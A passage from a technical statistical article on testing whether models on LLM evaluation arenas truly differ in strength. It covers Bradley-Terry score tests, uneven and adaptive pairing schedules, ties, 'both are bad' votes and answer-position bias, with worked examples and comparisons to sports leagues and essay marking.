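We can also derive $S$ without the Bradley-Terry model. If every battle is a coin flip, model $i$'s win total has variance $n_i/4$, and the totals of models $i$ and $j$ have covariance $-m_{ij}/4$. The covariance matrix of the win totals is therefore exactly $L/4$. $S$ measures how far the totals are from half of each model's battles, after allowing for their variances and correlations. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $S$ is also a natural test for differences in strength.

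Han and colleagues compare the models to points in an electrical network. A wire joins each pair, and it conducts better the more often the two models have battled. Surplus wins act like currents fed into the network, and strengths like the resulting voltages. A thick wire joins A and B, but only thin ones lead to C. A and B's 80 battles against each other therefore provide a lot of information about the gap between them, but almost none about how either compares with C.

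On a balanced schedule, every pair meets $K$ times, so the diagonal entries of $L$ are $K(N-1)$ and all others are $-K$. Multiplying this matrix by any list that sums to zero just multiplies the list by $NK$. The pseudo-inverse divides by $NK$, and

$$S = \frac{4\sum_i (W_i - G/2)^2}{NK} = (N-1)\,\text{RSD}^2.$$

This is David's statistic from the balanced case. It also suggests a version of the ratio for uneven schedules, $\sqrt{S/(N-1)}$, which equals the RSD when the schedule is balanced. For A, B and C, this ratio is 1.90.

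### Software and a related test

Statisticians published an equivalent test, the Skillings–Mack test, in 1981. It extends the Friedman test, which checks whether treatments differ when each person ranks all of them, to people who rank only some. *The Skillings–Mack test (Friedman test when there are missing data)* (Chatfield and Mander, 2009) gives the formula and a program for the statistics package Stata.

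The Skillings–Mack test can be applied to an arena by treating each battle as a person who ranked two models. The winner gets rank 2 and the loser rank 1. The test subtracts the average rank, 1.5, and multiplies by a weight, which for two models is $\sqrt{12/3} = 2$. Each win therefore counts as +1 and each loss as −1, so a model's total is its wins minus its losses, which is twice its surplus. The test's covariance matrix for these totals is $L$. Substituting the totals and $L$ into the Skillings–Mack formula gives exactly $S$.

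R users can run the test with the *Skillings.Mack* package from R-universe, which provides both chi-square and simulated p-values. It is also easy to write the calculation directly by removing one model's row and column from $L$ and its entry from the list of surpluses, then solving the remaining equations. Any model can be removed, because its surplus is minus the sum of the others'. Even for 427 models, the calculation takes a computer a fraction of a second.

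For A, B and C, the likelihood ratio test gives a statistic of 7.7 and a p-value of 0.021, close to the score test's 0.027. But it requires fitting the strengths, which can fail when results are one-sided. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that has won every battle has no finite estimated strength, because a higher strength always fits its record better. The score test avoids this problem because it starts from equal strengths and needs no fit.

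### DSArena without the matchup table

DSArena's published results table lists battles and wins but not which models were paired, so we can't calculate $S$ from it, only a lower limit. The squares of the numbers in the last column of the DSArena table above add up to 717, and $S$ must be at least half of that, or about 359, whatever the pairings were.

The reason is that each battle affects exactly two models. If two models have fought only each other, their squared distances from 50% are the same evidence counted twice, and $S$ is exactly half the sum. No schedule can involve more double counting than that. In algebra, $(s_i - s_j)^2$ is never more than $2s_i^2 + 2s_j^2$, so for any strengths

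$$\sum_{i<j} m_{ij}(s_i - s_j)^2 \le 2\sum_i n_i s_i^2.$$

So $L$ is at most twice the diagonal matrix of battle totals. Inverting reverses the inequality, which produces the factor of one half.

The 5% critical value on 11 degrees of freedom is 19.7, so if DSArena's votes are independent coin flips under the baseline, they rule out equal strengths by a very large margin. Repeat voters could make the votes less independent, but hardly enough to make equal strengths plausible. The true value of $S$ is probably well above the limit. It would be about 645 if the models met in proportion to how often each appeared.

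The limit is less useful for small competitions. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 matches of a strategy game against each other, with each model playing between 3 and 15. If the one draw counts as half a win for each side, the ASD is 0.292. The arithmetic mean of the match counts gives a ratio of 1.57, and the harmonic mean gives 1.45. The squared distances add up to 31.5, so $S$ is at least 15.8. The critical value on 14 degrees of freedom is 23.7, so the totals don't show whether $S$ is significant. Ricci has published every replay, so anyone could count the pairings.

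### When to simulate, and when the schedule itself is a problem

The chi-square approximation is doubtful when some models have only a few battles, as in Ricci's data. Chatfield and Mander recommend simulation for small samples and find that the chi-square p-value tends to be too large, especially when it is 0.01 or less. In an example with eight people and three speaking conditions, the chi-square formula gave a p-value of 0.0013, while 100,000 simulations estimated it as zero.

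Very uneven schedules also call for caution. Han and colleagues note that estimated strengths on large leaderboards need not follow a normal distribution when the comparison graph is severely imbalanced, even if it is well connected. They were not discussing the score test, but $S$ also relies on a normal approximation.

The usual theory assumes that the number of models stays fixed as battles accumulate, but large arenas keep adding models. *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions* (2023) extends the theory of the likelihood ratio test to Bradley-Terry models with a growing number of strengths. For the score test, simulation is simpler. The schedule stays the same in every run, so the program needs to compute $L^{+}$ only once.

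Simulation cannot help if the models form separate groups that never met. Bong and Rinaldo point out that no amount of data can then rank a model in one group against a model in another. This could happen if an arena's image models fought only other image models. $S$ would then test for differences within the groups, and its degrees of freedom would be $N$ minus the number of groups. DSArena does not have this problem because all 66 pairs of its models met.

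The test also assumes that results did not affect the schedule. Fang and colleagues note that the standard theory treats outcomes as independent once we know which pairs met. Suppose an arena drops any new model that loses most of its first 20 battles. Even if all the models are equally good, some will be unlucky and leave with low win rates from few battles, while those that start well will keep playing and their win rates will drift back towards 50%. Coin flips on the final schedule will not reproduce that pattern, so a simulation would have to include the rule for dropping models.

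### Weighting, minimum counts and the full test

Instead of changing the ISD, we can change the ASD so that models with more battles count for more:

$$\text{ASD}_w^2 = \frac{\sum_i n_i (w_i - 0.5)^2}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

When each model is weighted by its number of battles, the expected variance of the win rates under the equal-strength baseline is 0.25 divided by the arithmetic mean of the battle counts. The arithmetic mean is therefore correct if the ASD uses the same weights. For DSArena, the weighted ratio is 7.7, close to the incorrect 7.5. The weighted ratio measures a slightly different spread from the unweighted one, because models that users met more often count for more.

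Weighting stops rarely tested models from dominating the ratio, but it doesn't account for which models faced each other. In the first three-model example, A and B receive most of the weight because they have 90 battles each, although 80 of those battles were against each other. The table compares the methods on that example, and its last column gives the probability of a result at least as large if every battle were a coin flip.

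| Method | Result for A, B and C | p-value from chi-square | p-value from coin flips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ratio with arithmetic mean | 2.86 | 0.0003 | 0.012 |
| Ratio with harmonic mean | 2.26 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Ratio weighted by battles | 1.63 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Score test | 7.2 | 0.027 | 0.028 |

The p-values in the last column are all valid because each accounts for the actual schedule. They differ because the methods weight C's results differently. The score test is the best default because its weights match the information each battle provides about differences in strength.

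Another common remedy is to leave out models with too few battles. This makes the remaining counts more similar, so the choice of mean matters less. If we drop DSArena's four models with fewer than 150 battles, the arithmetic mean of the remaining counts is 449 and the harmonic mean is 434. But the ratio rises from 6.2 to 9.6, mainly because the remaining models have more battles and a smaller ISD. This makes it hard to compare ratios between arenas with different cut-offs.

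A cut-off can also discard evidence. A minimum of 50 battles would remove C from the example and leave A and B tied at 40–40, with a ratio of zero. Anyone who uses a cut-off should choose it before looking at the win rates, and should remove the excluded models' battles from the other models' totals. Otherwise the remaining wins may not add up to half of the remaining battles. The figure of 9.6 has this flaw, because the published totals do not show which battles to remove.

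For a leaderboard with uneven counts, the harmonic-mean ratio describes the spread reasonably well when only win and battle totals are available. The score test is better for a p-value, and the only additional data it needs are the matchup counts. Its baseline does not depend on the opponent mix, because if all models are equally strong, each has an even chance against any opponent. When models differ in strength, a model's win rate also depends on which opponents it met.

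## What changes when models face different opponents

The harmonic mean corrects for differences in the number of battles each model fights, but not for differences in their opponents. When models vary in strength, their win rates depend on how their battles are divided among opponents, but the ISD does not. The same models can therefore produce a high ratio on one schedule and a low ratio on another.

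### Four models on two schedules

Suppose an arena has two strong models and two weak ones, with 100 battles each and no ties. A strong model beats a weak one 75% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 191 rating points. The two strong models split their battles against each other evenly, as do the two weak ones.

With uniform pairing, each model fights a third of its battles against each of the others. A strong model has an expected win rate of $(0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.667$, and a weak one 0.333. If the arena instead holds 80% of battles inside each class to make contests closer, the strong models' expected win rate drops to $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.55$, and the weak models' rises to 0.45.

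The ISD is 0.05 on both schedules. The expected square of the ASD is the squared distance of these win rates from 0.5, plus the variance due to luck:

| Schedule | Squared distance from 0.5 | Variance due to luck | Typical ASD | Typical ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform pairing | 0.0278 | 0.0021 | 0.173 | 3.5 |
| 80% inside each class | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 0.070 | 1.4 |

For four models, a ratio of 3.5 is very strong evidence that they differ, but a ratio of 1.4 is not significant, because the 5% critical value is 1.61 on a balanced schedule and about 1.68 on the clustered one. The clustered value is higher because models in the same class mostly play each other, which makes their win totals depend more on each other.

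On the clustered schedule, a test based on the ratio would detect the difference about 17% of the time, compared with about 79% for the score test from the previous section. Of the 200 battles, 40 are between a strong and a weak model, and the stronger model wins about 30 of them. Those 40 battles are good evidence of a difference, but the ratio combines them with 160 battles between equally strong models, which makes the difference harder to detect.

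### How an easy opponent mix reverses the order

An uneven mix of opponents can also put models in the wrong order. For example, a fifth model rated halfway between the strong and weak models would lose to a strong one 63% of the time and beat a weak one 63% of the time. In the table, each model has 100 battles, and the fifth model faces mostly weak opponents.

| Model | Opponents | Expected win rate | Average chance against the other four |
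|---|---|---:|---:|
| Each strong model | 80 strong, 10 middling, 10 weak | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| Middling model | 20 strong, 80 weak | 58.0% | 50.0% |
| Each weak model | 10 strong, 40 middling, 50 weak | 42.1% | 34.2% |

The middling model has the highest win rate, and more battles on the same schedule would only make its lead look more certain. Gilbert and Wells treat the draw of opponents as a separate form of luck, and criticise measures based on raw win rates for mixing it up with skill. Their example is online video games, where matchmaking keeps nearly every player's win rate close to 50%. These games still involve skill, since a professional easily beats a novice on the rare occasions when they meet.

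### Field win probability

The last column of that table is the field win probability, a model's average chance of winning when every other model is an equally likely opponent. Lee and colleagues define it for sports teams. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$, then

$$p_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - 0.5)^2.$$

They take $\sigma^2$ as the quantity worth measuring and the squared ASD as a biased estimate of it. Their formula for the bias becomes clearer if we write $q_i$ for the win rate a model would expect on its actual schedule:

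$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASD}^2] - \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(w_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\Big[(q_i - 0.5)^2 - (p_i - 0.5)^2\Big].$$

The first term is luck, which always makes the spread look larger but shrinks as battles accumulate. The second comes from the opponent mix. It can be positive or negative, and more battles don't shrink it if the mix stays the same. For the four models on the clustered schedule, luck adds 0.0024 and the mix subtracts 0.0253, so the squared ASD falls far below the true value of 0.0278.

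Lee and colleagues correct the ASD by removing its bias. Their simulations and applications to real leagues confirm that this still works when schedules are unbalanced. They also prove that, as a league grows, a raw win rate settles on $q_i$, while the plain average of a team's win rates against each opponent settles on $p_i$. We can build a simple estimator of the same kind from those averages. If $\hat p_{ij}$ is model $i$'s observed win rate in its $m_{ij}$ battles with $j$, and $\tilde p_i$ is the plain average of these rates over all opponents, then

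$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[(\tilde p_i - 0.5)^2 - \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{j \ne i}\frac{\hat p_{ij}(1-\hat p_{ij})}{m_{ij}-1}\right].$$

The subtracted part estimates the variance due to luck. This estimator is unbiased on any fixed schedule where every pair has met at least twice, but it is noisy if some pairs have met only a few times, because ten battles against one opponent count as much as eighty against another.

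The correction can change conclusions. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator of Competitive Balance in Sports Leagues* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2016) compared English Premier League football with Korean professional baseball from 2000 to 2015. The RSD implied that the two leagues were about equally balanced, but the corrected measure showed that Korean baseball was more balanced. The baseball teams play many more games than the football clubs' 38, and more games raise the RSD when teams differ in strength.

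Lee and colleagues say that comparing different leagues by their RSD is invalid, but they accept comparisons of one league over time if the season length stays the same. An arena rarely meets that condition, because its vote counts grow every day and its opponent mix changes whenever a model joins or leaves.

Another of their simulations let team strengths fluctuate during the season. When the teams were equal on average but fluctuated strongly, the spread of win probabilities was about 5 percentage points at a typical moment, but the spread of their season averages was 0.5 points. The discrepancy was much smaller when teams also had lasting differences. A model's field win probability therefore describes its average strength over the voting period, which matters if a developer changes the model without changing its name.

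### Filling in the battles that never happened

A plain average over opponents needs results for every pair. Arena has about 100 text votes per pair on average, but none for pairs where one model was retired before the other was added. A Bradley-Terry fit estimates strengths that give $p_{ij}$ for every pair, even those without votes, and averaging these over opponents gives the field win probabilities. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the clustered and uniform schedules give the same field win probabilities apart from noise.

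If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the schedule of battles again affects the fitted scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit finds the member of the Bradley-Terry family closest to the actual preferences in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In an ordinary fit, pairs with more battles count for more in that divergence.

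Three models can beat each other in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each 70% of the time. All three then have a field win probability of 50%. If A and B meet 80 times and the other pairs 10 times each, the fit will typically put A's field win probability at about 62% and B's at 38%. If every pair met equally often, it would correctly put all three at 50%.

Reweighting adjusts for uneven pairing without changing the schedule. Each battle gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability that the arena would choose that pair, so rare matchups count for more. Chiang and colleagues used these weights for both the table of pairwise win rates and the Bradley-Terry fit, to estimate the scores that uniform pairing would give. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) applies them to win counts from Arena votes.

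On the clustered four-model schedule, a battle between classes gets eight times the weight of a battle inside a class. A strong model's expected win rate rises from 55% back to 66.7%, as under uniform pairing. The price is more noise, because the result now rests mostly on 20 of each model's 100 battles. If battle $b$ has weight $v_b$, the baseline for reweighted win rates is

$$\text{ISD}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{0.25\sum_b v_b^2}{\left(\sum_b v_b\right)^2},$$

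where the inner sums run over model $i$'s battles. In the example the ISD rises from 0.050 to 0.077, as if each model had only 42 battles. The typical ratio is then about 2.3. That is better than the 1.4 from raw win rates but below the 3.5 from uniform pairing, because no weighting can replace battles that didn't take place. Anyone who reweights the win rates but keeps the old ISD will get about 3.6, which is too high.

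The best method depends on the purpose. The score test can check whether the models are equally strong without a correction for the mix of opponents. Field win probabilities from a Bradley-Terry fit are usually the most practical way to describe how far apart the models are on a large arena. Reweighting is worth adding if the votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model and most pairs have met often.

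### How Arena chooses pairs

Arena's rule for choosing pairs has changed several times. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues described an active rule, which favoured the pairs where one more vote would shrink the confidence interval most. The probability of choosing pair $a$ at time $t$ was

$$P_t(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{t,a,a}}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{t,a,a}}{n_a+1}},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of votes on the pair so far and $\hat\Sigma_{t,a,a}$ is the estimated variance of its results. If two pairs had the same variance but one had 100 votes and the other 400, the rule would choose the first about eight times as often. The platform also concentrated votes on models of similar performance, as in the clustered schedule above.

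By May 2025 the platform was using fixed weights of 5 for a new model until it had 3,000 votes, 3 for each top-ten model, and 1 for most others (LMArena, 2025). If it drew both models in proportion to these weights, a given pair of top-ten models would meet roughly nine times as often as a pair with weights of 1.

Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, made sampling "typically uniform" for public models, with adjustments such as more traffic for new or leading ones. The current version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the uniform default but mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Both versions set a minimum of 20% of battles between public models. Up to 80% could therefore involve an unreleased model that isn't on the leaderboard, and anyone computing win rates has to decide whether to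 keep those battles.

Practice has not always matched policy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that from January to March 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles. The highest share for any one model was 22% at xAI, 18% at Meta and only 3.3% at the startup Reka. The paper also counted 205 models whose traffic had fallen to almost nothing without an announcement, compared with 47 on the official list of retired models.

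Arena says its scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities, because its regression reweights battles. This claim about opponent mix is reasonable if every pair of models keeps some minimum chance of meeting, as the theory of Chiang and colleagues requires. A retired model can't meet a new one, and reweighting can't replace the missing votes, so the comparison between them depends entirely on the Bradley-Terry model.

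Retiring models matters more when users' prompts also change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated four models on two types of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% of the time on the second. As battles shifted towards the second type, a model that had already been retired would keep a rating based mostly on the first. The paper concludes that such retirements make rankings unreliable.

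### When earlier results decide later battles

Reweighting also doesn't correct a test that treats the schedule as fixed when earlier results have influenced it. This problem arises when leading models get extra traffic, because which models lead depends partly on luck, but not when new models do, because a model's arrival date doesn't depend on its votes.

The size and direction of the error depend on the rule for allocating battles. Suppose a large arena of equally good models gives each one 100 battles, then gives the top tenth another 300. The extra battles pull the leaders' lucky win rates back towards 50%, and the ratio will typically be about 0.88 instead of 1, even with the correct harmonic mean. If the arena instead retires the bottom tenth after 100 battles and gives all the others another 300, the retired models keep their unlucky records, and the ratio will typically be about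 1.28. The 5% critical value for fifty models is 1.16, so the test would usually indicate real differences between these models even though they are equally good.

Developers can have a similar effect by withdrawing models. Arena lets them test several unreleased versions, see the results and release whichever they like. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B in March 2025. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The gap was well within the margins of error, but a developer who published only the better score would have gained several places by luck. Arena now reduces this effect by marking such scores as preliminary until the model has enough votes cast after its release.

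Pairing models with similar records can make the ratio useless. In a Swiss tournament, a format common in chess, each round pairs players with the same number of wins so far. With 16 models and four rounds, one model always finishes with four wins, four with three, six with two, four with one, and one with none. The ASD and the ISD are then both exactly 0.25, so the ratio is 1 whether the models are identical or the best model never loses.

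### Evidence from school essays

Researchers in educational assessment ran into the same problem about a decade ago. In comparative judgement, examiners choose the better of two pieces of student work. A Bradley-Terry model then turns their choices into a scale. The adaptive version pairs work of similar estimated quality, because close contests are more informative.

Early studies that used adaptive pairing reported very high reliability, which is the estimated share of score variation that reflects real differences. For win rates on a balanced schedule, the equivalent figure is about $1 - 1/\text{RSD}^2$, so a reliability of 0.8 corresponds to an RSD of about 2.2. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data.

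Reported reliability can also be inflated when the judges are real people. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes a trial in which two teams ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reported reliability was 0.95, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.64. The gap was much smaller in two mathematics studies with the same software, where the reliability was about 0.9 and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87.

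The clearest experiment is by Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello, who had examiners judge the same 150 English essays under adaptive and random pairing. The examiners also compared 20 of the essays with one another in a near-complete round robin. Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed the data in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024). The last column gives Bramley and Vitello's original estimate of the standard deviation of the strengths, in log-odds.

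| Data | Judges | Judgements per essay | Standard deviation of strengths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adaptive pairing | 18 | 14.4 | 4.65 |
| Random pairing | 16 | 13.3 | 1.77 |
| All data combined | 34 | 31.3 | 1.52 |

An essay one standard deviation above the average would beat an average essay 99% of the time by the adaptive estimate, but 82% of the time by the combined estimate. The essays were the same, so most of that difference must come from the method.

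Hamilton and Tawn explain that when two strong essays meet, one has to win, and the fit then rates it very highly for beating a strong opponent. Enough further comparisons would correct the error, but with about 14 per essay it often remains. The Bradley-Terry likelihood is the same whether the schedule was adaptive or random, so identical votes give identical estimates, but adaptive pairing is more likely to produce votes that lead to extreme estimates.

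Adaptive pairing can pull win rates towards 50%, which lowers the RSD when models differ. It can also exaggerate the differences between the strengths fitted by a Bradley-Terry model. Computing field win probabilities from that fit avoids the first problem but may introduce the second.

The software's developers responded by making the pairing less adaptive. According to Kimbell, the original program aimed for pairs in which the better piece would win about two-thirds of the time. After simulating 100 pieces of work over 40 rounds, the developers recommended pairing pieces further apart in quality, so that the better one would win 82% to 92% of the time, and running at least 12 to 15 rounds before trusting the reliability figure. Bramley accepted the solution but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble, since random pairing is safe and only somewhat slower.

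The bias shrinks as comparisons accumulate, so it is probably small for models with thousands of votes on Arena. A new arena that pairs models adaptively and has a few dozen battles per model is much like the essay studies.

### Simulating the sampling rule

The remedy is to simulate how the arena chose its battles as well as who won them. Each run starts with no votes, uses the sampling rule to pick a pair based on the simulated results so far, flips a coin for the winner, and repeats. It also applies the arena's rules for retiring models and for stopping. For the Swiss tournament, every run would give a ratio of exactly 1, so the p-value would always be 1. The simulation therefore needs a statistic that can respond to differences in strength, such as the score statistic.

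Hamilton and Tawn used the same idea to correct estimated strengths. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model, used its strengths to simulate the whole assessment 40 times, and subtracted the average error. For Swiss pairing, they kept only the first round of the real schedule because later rounds depended on results. In tests with 100 items and 20 rounds, the correction brought the bias close to zero. They couldn't apply it to the adaptive essay study because the details of its scheduling algorithm weren't available.

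Arena has the same problem. Its 2024 formula and 2025 weights are specific enough for an approximate simulation, but its current policy gives no numbers for the adjustments. An analyst can get around this by choosing the models using votes up to a certain day and then testing only the votes from the following week. Luck in the earlier votes may affect which models are chosen and how often they meet, but it can't affect the coin flips in the later votes. This works as long as the arena doesn't change its sampling or retire any of the chosen models in response to that week's results.

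## Allowing for ties, answer position and repeat voters

The calculations so far treat each battle as an independent coin flip that always produces a winner. On real arenas, many votes are ties, some voters favour whichever answer they see first, and a few people cast a large share of the votes. Ties make the spread expected from chance smaller than the coin-flip formula implies, while repeat voters usually make it larger.

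### How ties change the ISD

Sports economists developed the ratio mainly for American sports such as baseball and basketball, where draws almost never happen. Draws are more common in football. *A mathematical take on the competitive balance of a football league* (Deb, 2021) reports that about 19% of Premier League matches and 29% of matches in the top Spanish and French leagues were draws in 2018–19. The share is higher still in arenas. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly 30–40% of battles in three public arena datasets had no winner.

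A tie gives each model half a win, which is exactly the average, so it adds nothing to the spread. If a share $d$ of battles are ties and equal models split the rest, a model scores 1 with probability $(1-d)/2$, 0 with the same probability, and 0.5 otherwise. The variance of one battle is then $(1-d)/4$ instead of 1/4, and

$$\text{ISD} = \sqrt{\frac{1-d}{4G}}.$$

When models have different numbers of battles but similar tie shares, the harmonic mean $H$ replaces $G$. The table shows how ignoring ties changes a correct ratio of 1.40.

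| Share of ties | No-tie formula overstates the ISD by | A ratio of 1.40 appears as |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5% | 1.33 |
| 20% | 12% | 1.25 |
| 30% | 20% | 1.17 |
| 40% | 29% | 1.08 |

For twenty models the 5% critical value is 1.26, so a tie share of 20% is enough to make this result non-significant. Using the no-tie formula when there are ties makes the test too conservative. With 30% ties, twenty equal models would produce a "significant" ratio only about 0.1% of the time instead of 5%.

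In the earlier example, five models with 80 battles each had win rates from 0.40 to 0.60, which gave a ratio of 1.26 and a p-value of 0.17. If 6 of the 20 battles between each pair were ties and the win rates stayed the same, the ISD would fall from 0.056 to 0.047, the ratio would rise to 1.51 and the p-value would drop to 0.058. The same win rates would be stronger evidence that the models differ, because fewer battles could have moved them away from one half.

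### The argument over points schemes

Economists took some time to agree on this formula. In 2006 Cain and Haddock calculated the ratio for the first season of the English Football League, 1888–89, when twelve teams played 22 games each. They correctly allowed for draws when they measured the spread of points totals, assuming that 25% of games were drawn, but in a footnote they recommended the no-draw formula, $0.5/\sqrt{G}$, for the spread of points percentages. Fort used the same formula in his 2007 reply. He concluded that the number of points a league gives for a win or a draw makes no difference when percentages are used, so researchers had to choose between percentages and totals according to their purpose.

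Owen (2010), in *Measuring Competitive Balance in Sports with Draws*, showed that this choice came from the mistaken footnote. Totals and percentages give the same ratio under any points scheme if the ISD allows for draws in both cases. For 1888–89, the ratio is 1.96 with two points for a win and one for a draw, compared with 1.69 from the no-draw formula. Changing the points scheme has only a small effect, as three points for a win and one for a draw gives 1.89.

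Counting a tie as half a win is equivalent to the two-point scheme. It is the natural choice for an arena because it keeps the average win rate at 0.5 in a balanced schedule. Under the three-point scheme with 30% ties, models would average 45% of the available points.

Owen also found a correlation of 0.98 between the no-draw ratio and the correct one over fourteen Premier League seasons. The simpler formula is therefore good enough for following one league over time if its share of draws is fairly stable, but not for a test against chance, which depends on the level of the ratio.

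### The score test needs only decisive votes

The equal-strength score test uses each model's surplus, the number of wins above half its battles. If model $i$ has $W_i$ wins, $T_i$ ties and $c_i$ decisive battles, its surplus is

$$W_i + \frac{T_i}{2} - \frac{c_i + T_i}{2} = W_i - \frac{c_i}{2}.$$

The ties cancel. Given which battles were decisive, the surplus has variance $c_i/4$ under the equal-strength baseline, so the whole test can use decisive votes alone:

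$$S = 4\left(W - \tfrac{c}{2}\right)^{\top} L_c^{+}\left(W - \tfrac{c}{2}\right),$$

where $L_c$ is the schedule matrix built only from decisive battles. A common mistake is to count ties as half-wins but leave them in the matrix. If every pair has the same tie share, this multiplies $S$ by $1-d$. In the five-model example it would give 6.4 instead of 9.1.

The ratio also stays the same if we drop the ties and every model has the same tie share. Dropping them raises both the ASD and the ISD by the same factor. If tie shares differ between models, the two versions of the ratio will differ a little, because half-wins pull the models with more ties closer to 0.5. To keep the ties in that case, we can use

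$$\text{ISD}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{c_i}{4n_i^2},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of all battles, including ties.

Tang and colleagues found that ties on arenas contain little evidence that two models are close, so leaving them out loses little of it. In 106,000 text battles, the chance of a tie barely depended on the gap between the two models' ratings. Ties were less common only in the most unequal tenth of battles, by between 4% and 11%. The prompt mattered more. In a sample of 3,000 battles, ties were 37% more likely than average for prompts that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy, and 35% more likely for those it rated as highly objective.

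They also found that four rating systems that normally update after every battle, including Elo, predicted later results about 0.5% to 3% more accurately, in relative terms, when ties didn't change the ratings. Removing the same number of battles at random gave no such improvement.

### Votes for "both are bad"

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.8 million blind votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Of these, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so 36% had no winner. With that many votes lacking a winner, the no-tie formula overstates the ISD by about 25%.

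The ratio and the score test treat "both are bad" as a tie because neither model gains on the other, but the two votes mean different things. Chen and colleagues model a voter as rejecting both answers when even the better one falls below the voter's standard. Such a vote is evidence about how good the pair is, but not about which model is better. If an arena failed to separate ten models that users mostly dislike, its ratio would therefore look the same as for ten equally good ones.

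Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. The stronger model's share of decisive votes also showed no trend in 2024. Voters were becoming harder to satisfy, but they chose between two answers much as before.

This drift affects win rates that count "both are bad" as half a win. A model that wins 60% of its decisive votes has a win rate of 56.7% if a third of its votes have no winner, but 56.0% if 40% have none. A model tested mostly in later months would look slightly closer to average for that reason alone. The score test avoids this because it uses only decisive votes.

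### Answer position as home advantage

In most team sports, the home team wins more than half the time. King and Owen put the figure at about 60% for the Premier League, counting draws as half a win. Trandel and Maxcy (2011), in *Adjusting Winning-Percentage Standard Deviations and a Measure of Competitive Balance*, showed that home advantage makes the records of equal teams vary less. It makes each game more predictable, and it cancels out over a season in which every team plays half its games at home. Ignoring it makes the ISD too large and the ratio too small.

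An arena's counterpart is a preference for the answer on the left, at the top, or shown first. Let $h$ be the probability that a voter picks the first of two equally good answers. The effect on the baseline depends on how the arena assigns positions:

| How the arena assigns positions | Expected win rate of an equal model | Variance of one decisive battle |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random for each battle | 0.5 | 0.25 |
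| Each model first in exactly half its battles | 0.5 | $h(1-h)$ |
| One model always first | $h$ for that model | $h(1-h)$ |

When positions are random, two equal models are equally likely to be shown first, so each has exactly a one-half chance of winning however strong the position preference is, and the coin-flip baseline needs no correction. When positions are exactly balanced, as in a football league, the correction is usually small. The ISD falls by 2% if $h$ is 0.6 and by 20% if $h$ is 0.8.

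Fixed positions are a much bigger problem. Suppose an arena has five old models and five new ones, all equally good, and every battle pairs an old model with a new one. Each model has 400 decisive battles, the new model's answer always comes first, and voters pick the first answer 55% of the time. The new models will win about 55% of their battles and the old ones about 45%. The ratio will typically be about 2.2, which looks like very strong evidence that the models differ. The votes alone can't show whether position or quality caused the difference in win rates.

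If positions are uneven but every model appears in both, we can correct the test. The expected number of wins for a model is $h$ for each decisive battle in which it came first and $1-h$ for each in which it came second. If $U_i$ is its actual wins minus that number, then

$$S_h = \frac{U^{\top}L_c^{+}U}{h(1-h)}.$$

This equals $S$ when $h$ is one half. It requires an estimate of $h$, which we can get by fitting a Bradley-Terry model with an added term for position.

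### What random positions cannot fix

Randomizing answer positions prevents false alarms, but a strong position preference still makes real differences harder to detect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived this in *OSCAR* for arenas that use language models as judges. They define $D$ as the judge's chance $h$ of picking the first of two equally good answers minus its chance of picking the second, so $D = 2h - 1$. When the two orders are equally common, the average preference between equal answers is still one half, but the judge's response to a small difference in quality shrinks to about $1 - D^2$ times what it would be without a position preference.

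The response falls by only 1% for a voter who picks the first answer 55% of the time, but it falls to 36% of its normal size for a judge who picks it 90% of the time. In the judge's case, a model that would otherwise win 55% of its battles would win about 52%, and detecting the difference would take nearly eight times as many votes. Recording the answer positions and using $S_h$ would reduce that to just under three times as many.

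Liu and colleagues found one such judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which chose the first response in more than 99% of judgements when it saw the same pairs in both orders. If positions are random, its votes are almost as random as coin flips. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, a ranking from model judges put claude-v1 first. After a correction for position, GPT-4 came first, which matched the ranking from human votes.

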